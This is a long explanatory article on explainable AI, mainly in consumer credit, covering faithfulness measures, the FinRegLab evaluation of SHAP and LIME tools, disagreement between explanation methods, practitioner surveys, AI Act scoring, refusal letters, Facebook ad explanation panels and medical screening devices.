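A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the named features alone produce nearly the full score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls sharply without them. In a credit file, testers can "remove" a feature by replacing its value with one from an approved profile.

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant, whose risk score is 9.5, only one reason. If the delinquency were the only problem, the score would be 3. If high credit use were the only problem, it would be 0, because high use raises the score only when the credit history is short. The delinquency is therefore the better reason by sufficiency, since it leaves a smaller gap from the full score (6.5, against 9.5 for credit use). But credit use is the better reason by comprehensiveness, because lowering it would cut the score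 by 4, while correcting the delinquency would cut it by 3.

SHAP's values for the four problems (3, 2.5, 2 and 2) also get an imperfect result on infidelity if the tester corrects one problem at a time, because correcting either of the last two lowers the score by 4 rather than 2. The values 3, 2.5, 4 and 4 would get a perfect result, even though they add up to 13.5, which is more than the whole score.

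Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Each explanation assigns a number to each feature, and the two features with the highest numbers form the list of reasons.

| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
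|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure prefers a different explanation. The model itself is not strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Choosing a measure for credit notices

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to what is left out of an explanation. A notice that lists "delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on the delinquency, or that the delinquency was enough for a refusal. Both claims are about the model, and one can be true while the other is false. They argue that the choice of which claim to test should depend on the setting, including the form of the explanation, the disclosure rules and the purpose of disclosure.

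These considerations are reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval line for American refusal notices, but they do not settle how to rank factors that act together. The Wells Fargo procedure splits a joint effect between the factors, which avoids counting the same 4 points twice but leaves credit use off the applicant's two-reason notice. Regulation B does not define the principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares.

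Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss problems that led to a penalty. Suppose a model applies a single penalty if either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and ask evaluators to report which measure they chose and why. This modest safeguard is useful because a lender that tried several measures could otherwise publish only the one that made its notices look best.

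### A test of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that companies sell to lenders for explaining credit models. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research centre, ran the project with researchers at Stanford. The team knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending.

The researchers took credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They used about half of the records to train four models and kept the rest for testing. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features. A larger neural network and XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosted model, used 652. The researchers counted applicants as refused if XGBoost predicted a default risk above 10 percent, and drew a random sample of 3,000 from this group.

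Five companies and four open-source tools then listed four features behind each refusal. Six of these nine entries used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP entries listed the features that raised the estimated risk most. The other two SHAP entries listed the features with the largest effect in either direction, so their lists could include a feature that had helped the applicant.

One test looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model approved that applicant, something else must have affected the decision. A second test improved the four features and measured how far the estimated risk fell. The first test resembles sufficiency, because it keeps the named features and lets the others vary, while the second is closer to comprehensiveness.

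| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools that listed increases in risk clearly did best. They also beat a stricter comparison that replaced each named feature with its most closely correlated feature. The two SHAP tools that didn't distinguish increases in risk from decreases did much worse on the neighbour test, with 15 to 24 percent of neighbours approved. LIME did little better than choosing features at random.

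For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbour test and LIME did better on the improvement test. This result, from real credit data, is the kind of reversal that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

Even good reasons for a refusal did little to show applicants how to get approved. With the complex models, improving the four features named by the best tool would have won approval for only 15 percent of the refused applicants. Some applicants were far from the approval threshold, and no four of the 652 features have much influence.

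The researchers therefore asked the companies separately for realistic changes that would lead to approval within a year. On average, the suggestions worked for 80 percent of applicants with the logistic regression, 36 percent with XGBoost and 27 percent with the larger neural network. One tool reached 98 percent with XGBoost by suggesting an average of 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, a company's suggested changes had nothing in common with the reasons it had given for the same refusal.

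The study did not cover the letters that applicants receive, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some features and the companies could not translate their results into the phrases lenders use. Nobody knew the correct reasons either, so the researchers could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. The researchers' models had also been through far less checking and revision than a lender's would.

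Later studies have tested open-source methods on public credit data. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP feature rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept much the same rank, but those in the middle varied more. The third or fourth reason in a notice may well come from that middle group. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on German credit data, with higher scores meaning more stable. Explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a gradient-boosted model. Neither study shows whether the commercial tools have improved since 2023.

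### How often explanations disagree

For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Some of this disagreement is superficial, as when one tool names payments 30 days late and another names payments 60 days late.

When Blattner and colleagues grouped features by what they measured, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, the better SHAP tools agreed on only 2.25 reasons out of four. The overlap reached 3.1 only with groups as broad as "mortgage" or "credit card", which would tell an applicant very little. These figures are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that most of the disagreement among the best tools disappears after allowing for related features.

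Different methods disagree more widely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0). It argues that many of these disagreements are not errors, because methods that use different reference profiles or fill in absent features differently calculate different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) also attributes disagreement to how methods treat absent features and interactions. It shows that correlated features alone can cause disagreement, even when the model has no interactions.

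That defence helps a researcher more than an applicant. If a bank can justify two different lists of reasons, the applicant still receives only one and has no way to know about the other.

A method can also do well on one property and badly on another. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested 3,240 explanations from each of SHAP and LIME. LIME's simple model typically reproduced about 55 percent of the variation in the real model's output near the case being explained, and in a fifth of cases it reproduced less than half. SHAP's values added up to the model's score almost perfectly, but the formula guarantees this, so it isn't evidence of stability. When the study replaced exact numbers with coarse bins, LIME's values typically changed less than SHAP's, even though LIME often fit the model badly.

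Switching models can also change the reasons given for a prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same predictions and found that in 35.4 percent of pairs, the two models ranked the features very differently. The share was below 20 percent for a banknote dataset with four features and above 60 percent for a text dataset with 856. All these explanations could be faithful, since two models can use features differently and still reach the same answer. A bank that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

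### Accuracy and interpretability

A bank could avoid the difficulty of explaining a complex model by using a readable one. Cynthia Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models predict less well, at least for data whose features are already meaningful, such as income or late payments.

Besides criticizing post hoc explanations, Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that when they do, at least one is likely to be simple. Interpretable models also help people notice mistakes in the data, so the next version may be better than a black box that nobody could check. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Rudin would require a company to show that no interpretable model is good enough before it uses a black box for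 a serious decision.

XGBoost's lead over logistic regression in the FinRegLab figures is weaker evidence against Rudin than it first appears, because XGBoost used 652 features and the logistic regression only 44. The researchers measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. XGBoost did so 87.1 percent of the time and the logistic regression 82 percent, a difference that matters to a large lender. The small neural network, which used the same 44 features as the logistic regression, scored 80.2 percent.

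One company also submitted a model designed to be easier to interpret, with only 20 features. The study does not match scores to companies, but the lowest score among the six company models was 84.4 percent, so the 20-feature model scored at most 2.7 percentage points below XGBoost. The company's method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how easy the model is to interpret.

Evite and colleagues cite research in which some interpretable financial models performed very well at little cost, but they also report that institutions usually find their most accurate models the least transparent. Both findings can be true if those institutions are comparing complex models with old scorecards rather than with the best modern additive models.

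Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and language. A single pixel or fragment of a word means almost nothing alone, so a neural network has to build its own features, which people cannot read. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung et al., 2024) points out that only the full model and its weights completely describe how a deep network works. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data, but ordinary opaque layers still calculate the similarity. No readable model comes close to a large language model at translating or summarising text. A lender that scores named items in a credit file has little excuse for not using a readable model, but one that uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements could not easily find a readable substitute.

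### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods for explaining complex models, including SHAP, LIME, Anchors and DiCE, against the AI Act's requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and whether it names only features that matter. They used ChatGPT to draft the ratings, then checked them against the published literature and changed all of them.

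A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties received a weight λ of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. Within each of three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), the score is a weighted average of the ratings r, rescaled so that 5 becomes 1:

Category score = Σ(λ × r) / Σλ

The overall score is the average of the category scores. A method scores zero if it produces the wrong kind of explanation for the article. LIME, for example, explains single cases, so it cannot provide the general description that Article 11 requires.

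SHAP scored highest for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, with 0.80 overall (1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity). Anchors came second with 0.68, followed by RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, with 0.67. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and Article 11 (0.76).

The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that test did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful. DiCE also scores 0.67 for Article 86 by the same formula, so changing a single rating by one point could decide second place.

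Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ratings only compare these ten methods with one another, and the Act also requires human oversight, data governance and documentation. The scores also describe a method in general, not how a bank uses it. SHAP received top marks for faithfulness, yet in the FinRegLab test two SHAP tools did badly on complex models because they ignored whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk. A bank could choose the highest-scoring method, make the same mistake, and send applicants reasons that had counted in their favour.

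## What researchers and companies report about their practice

A high rating for a method doesn't show how many people use it or whether they check the results, so researchers have counted published papers and questioned people who work with these methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Position*, and they argue that the field has produced methods faster than it has worked out what they are for.

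### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, from 2023 to 2025. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. They also used Gemini to answer 20 true-or-false questions about the 617 papers they analysed.

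About 77 percent of the papers mainly proposed a new method. Only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 percent reported a study with users. Tests of faithfulness were much more common, at 56 percent. But these tests can give conflicting results, so a good result on one is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

To check Gemini, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions and agreed with it on 88 percent. Three disagreements in 25 could mean a true error rate from about 3 to 31 percent, which makes figures as small as 11 percent uncertain. Gemini also recorded only what the papers claim. The choice of conferences affects the results too, because user studies are more common in human-computer interaction, a field with its own conferences. Even at two 2025 conferences in related fields, computer vision and language, almost 20 percent of the papers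 on explanation included a user study.

The research topics in explainable AI are changing. Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour through ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Mechanistic interpretability traces how the parts of a neural network work together to produce an output. The table compares their shares of papers with that of feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP and LIME. A paper can count under several topics.

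| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Concept-based explanations | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18% to 23% | 32% to 33% | 18% to 11% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 8% to 17% | 34% to 26% | 24% to 25% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20% to 30% | 28% to 34% | 15% to 15% |

Mechanistic work grew at all three conferences. Concept-based work was the largest topic, with 31 percent of papers overall, but its share fell at ICML. Feature attribution declined only at NeurIPS. The data cover just two years per conference, so only the growth of mechanistic work looks like a clear trend.

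That growth will be of little use to a lender with a gradient-boosted model, which has no neurons to examine. Only about 16 percent of the papers mainly studied models other than neural networks.

### What users of the methods say

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked with explanations, asking each about a recent project. The main results cover 34 of the 43 respondents, leaving out the nine who had used only interpretable models. Twenty-four of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the answers describe research projects better than commercial products.

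Feature attribution was by far the most common approach. Twenty-four of the 34 people (70.6 percent) had used it, and they named 16 techniques. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability. More than half said they chose their method because it was well documented or easy to implement, 47 percent because it was popular, and just 29 percent because rigorous research supported it.

Fifteen people (44.1 percent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not checked whether their explanations were correct, but assumed they were because the results matched their expectations. This is a weak test because an engineer at the bank, who would expect a delinquency to count against an applicant, might accept it as the explanation even if the model had refused the applicant because of the inquiries.

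Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8 percent) gave compliance with regulations as a goal. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, at 58.8 percent each, followed by debugging at 52.9 percent. The low figure for compliance does not show that companies ignore the law, because most respondents were academics, who rarely have to notify people of a refusal, and only ten respondents had produced explanations for non-experts.

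### From improvised to routine work

An early study of company practice, published by Umang Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, drew on about 50 interviews in fields such as finance, insurance and content moderation. *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals*, a summary by Partnership on AI, the non-profit behind the research, reports that explanations mainly helped engineers find and fix errors in their models and did much less for end users. The interviewees were practitioners, so the finding about end users reflects their view.

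For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), a study of manufacturing, Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people at the engineering company Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Some data scientists used LIME and saliency maps extensively to trace errors. Others doubted that such methods would work on complex models and relied instead on performance figures and tests that compare inputs with outputs.

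The interviewees found explanations most useful when talking with experts on the machinery. An engineer who knows a production line can tell whether a model relies on a sensible signal, but only if the explanation uses terms from the engineer's field. Cost and computing time made it hard to offer explanations in finished products, and companies had too few people who could interpret the results.

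Most of the safety engineers interviewed had not heard of explanation methods. Interviewees thought explanations could support a safety case but not make one alone, because a safety case has to show what causes a failure, while a machine learning model finds correlations. They disagreed about certification. Some wanted inspectors to test systems on hidden data without looking inside them, and others expected inspectors to demand that developers understand their models.

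All the study's researchers worked at Siemens, and so did many of their interviewees. The researchers also based their questions on mostly favourable hypotheses, such as that explanations improve development and testing. The interviewees' agreement with those hypotheses is therefore weaker evidence than the doubts they raised anyway.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies from before 2022 described practitioners improvising ways to interpret models, with little guidance or support from their employers. Studies since 2023 have more often described companies that set explicit goals for explainability, audit their models and assign staff to the work.

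In one study, German practitioners said their formal requirements came from regulation, client demands, risk management and internal ethics policies. Practitioners have also begun to adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features most relevant to a particular audience. Designers and programme managers, who rarely appear in the early studies, now often coordinate this work.

More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that even people responsible for this kind of work lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development. Studies published between 2023 and 2025 still describe practitioners who misread the output of interpretability tools or trust it too much. Start-ups find it especially hard to make time for explanation and bias testing.

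The trend towards routine practice is uncertain because most of these studies questioned different people at different companies. One follow-up study instead interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but the study was not specifically about explanation.

The corpus also relies heavily on what people say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed and questioned people as they worked and two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues, and they may want their employer to look good. An interviewee can truthfully describe a company's explanation process without knowing whether the explanations are correct or customers understand them.

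Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review has little evidence about practice there. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company makes explanation tools, and all nine had written studies of the kind they reviewed.

### Financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed British financial firms about AI since 2019. In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, 75 percent were using AI, up from 58 percent two years earlier, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it.

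The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. AI adoption had reached 86 percent (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), and 53 percent of the most important systems involved AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In 2024, a third of all AI uses came from suppliers, but that figure includes minor uses, so comparing it with the 53 percent does not show a trend. A bank that buys its scoring model depends on the supplier to explain a refusal.

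Firms supplied all these figures themselves, and the 2026 survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. Firms with large AI programmes may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the adoption figure. Firms may also interpret "partial understanding" differently. A bank that has tested its model thoroughly might still choose that answer out of caution, while a less careful bank might believe it understands its model completely.

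To find out how much explanation matters in finance, Evite and colleagues asked their twenty interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to give reasons for the order. Most treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use the system and could defend its results.

The reasons for the rankings were more informative than the rankings. Some people ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, which may also be why some respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not name it as a goal.

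One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said a system without explainability would not get approval. Two managers at the same bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Evite and colleagues cite no such rule, but a bank that believes there is one will probably avoid these models anyway.

Interviewees described more freedom where regulation was lighter. One had worked on a project in Asia that scored a bank's customers partly on how often they used its app and cash machines. The bank's credit card base grew by 40 percent after it introduced these black-box models. An executive at an AI vendor in a less mature market said regulators there did not really ask how a model worked.

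Cost also limits what firms offer. One developer described counterfactual explanations for a large model as "a very expensive search". Another interviewee used language models to put SHAP values into plainer words, which adds a step that can go wrong. A third stressed the need for constant manual checks.

Evite and colleagues found their first interviewees through an EU-funded research network and social media, then asked them to recommend others. Most worked for European institutions, where regulation may make compliance seem more important than it would elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that interviews can miss silent failures, such as abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems. They interviewed no loan applicants, so the study cannot show whether applicants found the explanations easier to understand than the bank's staff did.

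### Preparing for the AI Act

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, asked experts how companies would meet the AI Act's requirements. They contacted 50 people, of whom eight agreed to take part, and held the interviews between December 2024 and March 2025. All eight were based in Europe, and they included specialists in law, compliance and AI development.

Interviewees' main complaint was that the Act does not define what counts as transparent or interpretable. They also said that few companies have staff who can use explanation tools properly, and that SHAP is too technical for most end users. Several feared that companies would respond to vague rules with superficial explanations, only to comply. Interviewees wanted clearer standards, rules adapted to each sector, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision.

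Two interviewees said that transparency comes at the expense of accuracy. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one can reduce accuracy, although the loss may be small. Adding SHAP explanations to an existing model doesn't affect accuracy, because the model's predictions stay the same. The interviews are good evidence that some experts believe in a general trade-off, but not that one exists.

The interview guide probably encouraged complaints, since it included questions about which provisions were unclear and what challenges people foresaw. Six of the eight interviewees worked for consultancies or AI companies, some of which could profit if other businesses felt they needed expert help. The 42 people who did not take part may have had different views.

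The interviewees were also mostly predicting, because the high-risk rules did not apply then and still do not. The fear of box-ticking is plausible, since a bank can send a fluent letter without testing whether it matches how the model reached its decision. But eight interviews cannot show how many companies will do this.

### Whether to move beyond post hoc explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should change direction and stop trying to repair these methods. The paper has about fifty authors from universities and companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. They limit their criticism to post hoc explanations meant to help users trust complex models, especially deep neural networks and language models.

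They argue that if a second model matched a black box completely, it would make the black box interpretable, leaving nothing to explain. If the match is incomplete, the second model's account is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. This argument is close to Cynthia Rudin's and shares its weakness, which is that it does not rule out narrow claims about a single decision.

They also cite a review of 34 systems that produced explanations, chosen from 165 articles. Most offered shallow explanations and little interaction. The review found that people gained most when they could explore and adapt a system interactively, which few systems allowed. The articles date from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots were widespread, so the finding may not describe current systems.

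They mainly propose verification, in which experts in a field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify how well it performs, without claiming to explain how it works. They also propose firmer scientific foundations, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical study of models for its own sake.

Verification would be valuable in lending, but it could not replace reasons. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly check its predictions about the applicants it refuses. A certificate also would not reveal an error in an applicant's file.

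Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) also want researchers to move away from post hoc explanation, because different methods give conflicting explanations of the same case. They propose designing neural networks that are interpretable from the start instead.

Moshkovitz and colleagues take a milder position. They accept continued work on new methods, but want researchers to define the purpose of an explanation first and test it on the task it is meant to support. They reject the objection that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found designs that worked before anyone could explain why. They argue that improving predictions gave deep learning a clear sign of progress, and that explanation research has nothing comparable.

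Their own survey gives some support for keeping the current tools. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said they had helped moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all.

That is a reason to keep the tools for engineers. Afroogh and colleagues largely accept this, since they agree that explanations help with debugging. It is weaker evidence that explanations build justified trust. Respondents could name several goals but gave only one overall rating, so someone who wanted both to debug a model and to increase trust might have given a favorable rating after succeeding only at debugging. People who found the methods useful may also have been more likely to respond, and some may have felt helped by explanations they misunderstood.

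The nine people who used only interpretable models were even more satisfied. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. The group is too small to settle the argument, and its members may have had easier problems. However, they did not have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model.

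## What products tell the people they affect

The people an AI system affects see only the result, such as a refusal letter, a panel attached to an advertisement, a line on a clinic's screen or an email from an employer. Regulators and researchers know most about credit, because American lenders have to put their reasons in writing.

### Refusal letters

An American lender would probably base its letter to the refused applicant on one of the samples in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 standard reasons with a line for "other". It covers three of the applicant's four problems: delinquent credit obligations, the number of recent inquiries and limited credit experience. The fourth, high use of available credit, is not on the list. The closest item is excessive obligations in relation to income, but a person with a good income can still use up most of a small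 credit limit. The lender would have to write this problem in under "other", although it is the only one of the four that the applicant could fix quickly.

The sample letters also include a standard sentence saying that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision". This sentence directs questions about the refusal to the lender, but it is misleading if the lender refused mainly because of the bureau's score.

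A lender's software typically ranks the reasons with SHAP or a similar method and turns the top few into standard phrases called reason codes. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked whether their procedure for selecting reasons was accurate. After the examiners told them to test it, they changed their policies and submitted validation reports. The CFPB did not name the lenders or estimate how many letters were wrong.

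A refusal letter can also give the wrong reason when an employee fills it in. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out these allegations against Earnest, a student loan company: Staff who refused an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the company's models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into how that model had reached its decision.

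Earnest denied the allegations but paid $2.5 million to settle the case, which also concerned alleged discrimination. *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (DLA Piper, 2025) dates the settlement to July 2025. That month, examiners from two Federal Reserve Banks said they often found refusal reasons that were not specific enough, according to *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

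### Whether the reasons help

Even an accurate and specific letter may not help the applicant get approved. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public sets of credit data. They then checked whether the four features with the highest SHAP values included any that a refused applicant could change, without changing the others, to get approved. They gave each feature j a responsiveness score:

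μⱼ(x) = approved reachable files / all reachable files

A reachable file is one the applicant could have after changing feature j, along with anything that necessarily changes with it. In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one would lead to approval. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

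The table gives the results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

| Data | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed | No route to approval | SHAP's list includes a change that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |

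In the FICO data, some refused applicants had a single change that would have worked, and SHAP's list gave one to slightly more than half of them. No list of single changes could have helped the applicants who had no such change. The German result is extreme partly because people can change only nine of the 36 features in that dataset. Limiting the lists to features that people can change helped, but in the FICO data it raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7 percent.

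A list of features also leaves out which way to change them and by how much. In a further test with XGBoost, one applicant was using 99 percent of the available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Constraining the model, as Nair and colleagues recommend, would prevent such absurd results.

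Cheon and colleagues would list only features with a responsiveness score above zero and give no list to people who have no such features. The list would be a very useful supplement to the notice, particularly if the lender also told people when no single change would be enough. It could not replace the notice, which must give the principal reasons even if the applicant cannot change them.

There is less evidence on how well readers understand these letters. CNNMoney (2014) reported that only 10 percent of 200 lenders surveyed by the scoring company VantageScore said their customers understood reason codes well. The survey is old, and it recorded lenders' opinions rather than testing customers. VantageScore has since reworded its codes and points consumers to a website that explains them. Such advice usually comes from outside the notice, so it can't account for the lender's own model.

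### Advertisements and feeds

Facebook users can open a panel called "Why am I seeing this ad?" from any advertisement. It lists choices the advertiser made, such as an age range, a location, an interest or a list of existing customers. Since 2023 it has also had a section on the user's own activity, which machine learning models select.

The list of advertisers' choices was more informative when advertisers picked their audiences from detailed menus. Meta's Advantage+ system can now find the audience for them. If an advertiser specifies only adults in the United States, the panel can report that choice accurately but omit why Meta's model showed the ad to a particular person.

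Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, audited Facebook's ad explanation panels in early 2024. They recruited 201 Facebook users, who submitted 3,868 ads with their explanations over three rounds about a week apart. The researchers classed an ad as local if it offered something available only in a particular area, such as a house for sale, or gave a local address or phone number. For 67 percent of local ads, the panel contained only generic information, such as the user's age, gender, language or presence in the United States. For another 17 percent it mentioned an interest, and for 16 percent online activity.

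A person who sees an ad for a nearby dentist may learn only that the dentist wanted to reach American adults. Castleman and Korolova suspect Advantage+ is responsible, but they could not confirm this because Meta does not disclose which ads use it.

The researchers also tested a setting that lets users ask to see fewer ads on a topic. They assigned each participant one topic, either parenting or body weight control, and told a random half of each group to choose "See less". The table shows the average share of ads related to the topic, with partly related ads counted as half.

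| Topic and group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. The figures do not fully support this conclusion, because the "See less" group did better on both topics. Only 74 people used the setting, and nobody submitted more than 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had asked 141 participants who saw no relevant ads to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which may explain why ads about body weight increased in both groups.

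The finding about explanations is stronger. In the last round, most explanation panels on ads related to the participants' topics were generic, so people who had asked to see fewer of these ads could not find out why they still saw them.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act appears to require more. Users must be able to see the main parameters "used to determine the recipient" of an ad and, where applicable, how to change them. That wording is not limited to the advertiser's choices, so a panel that omits the platform's own selection may not comply. The audit examined ads shown to people in the United States, so it does not show a breach.

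Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and keep a public archive of ads. Meta publishes "system cards", which describe the kinds of signals that its feeds use. Users can learn from these global explanations that the system considers how often they interact with a friend, but not why one particular post appeared above another.

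The archives help researchers more than individual users, and only if they are complete. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for several breaches of the Act. One was that its ad archive lacked essential information, including who had paid for an ad.

Users could also run their own tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that creates fictional people who differ mainly in one attribute, such as age, and collects the ads that websites show to each. Fifteen people used it to check their guesses about targeting. The tool can show that age affects which ads appear, but it can't establish why a real user saw a particular ad.

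### Medical devices

Some screening devices report only a short result. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. If the images are good enough, it reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

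Nahar and colleagues reproduce the explanations that accompany a commercial retinopathy product and call them limited. A bare result like IDx-DR's does not show which signs in the image led to it or how often such results are wrong.

The error rate may matter more to the patient than a saliency map of the retina, which would not show how likely a positive result is to be correct. In the trial that supported its authorisation, IDx-DR detected about 87 percent of people who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90 percent of those who did not. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the condition, the device would refer about 87 of those 100 and about 90 people without it. A patient with a positive result would then have roughly an even chance of having the condition.

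Nahar and colleagues report that end users would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether third parties have audited it. They tend not to want technical explanations, which they expect not to understand. Patients may have the same preference.

Radiologists usually see more than a one-line result. Some products move urgent scans up the queue, and many mammography products mark suspicious areas and give them a score. Radiologists can check the software by inspecting the marked area, but the mark, like a saliency map, does not show why the software marked it.

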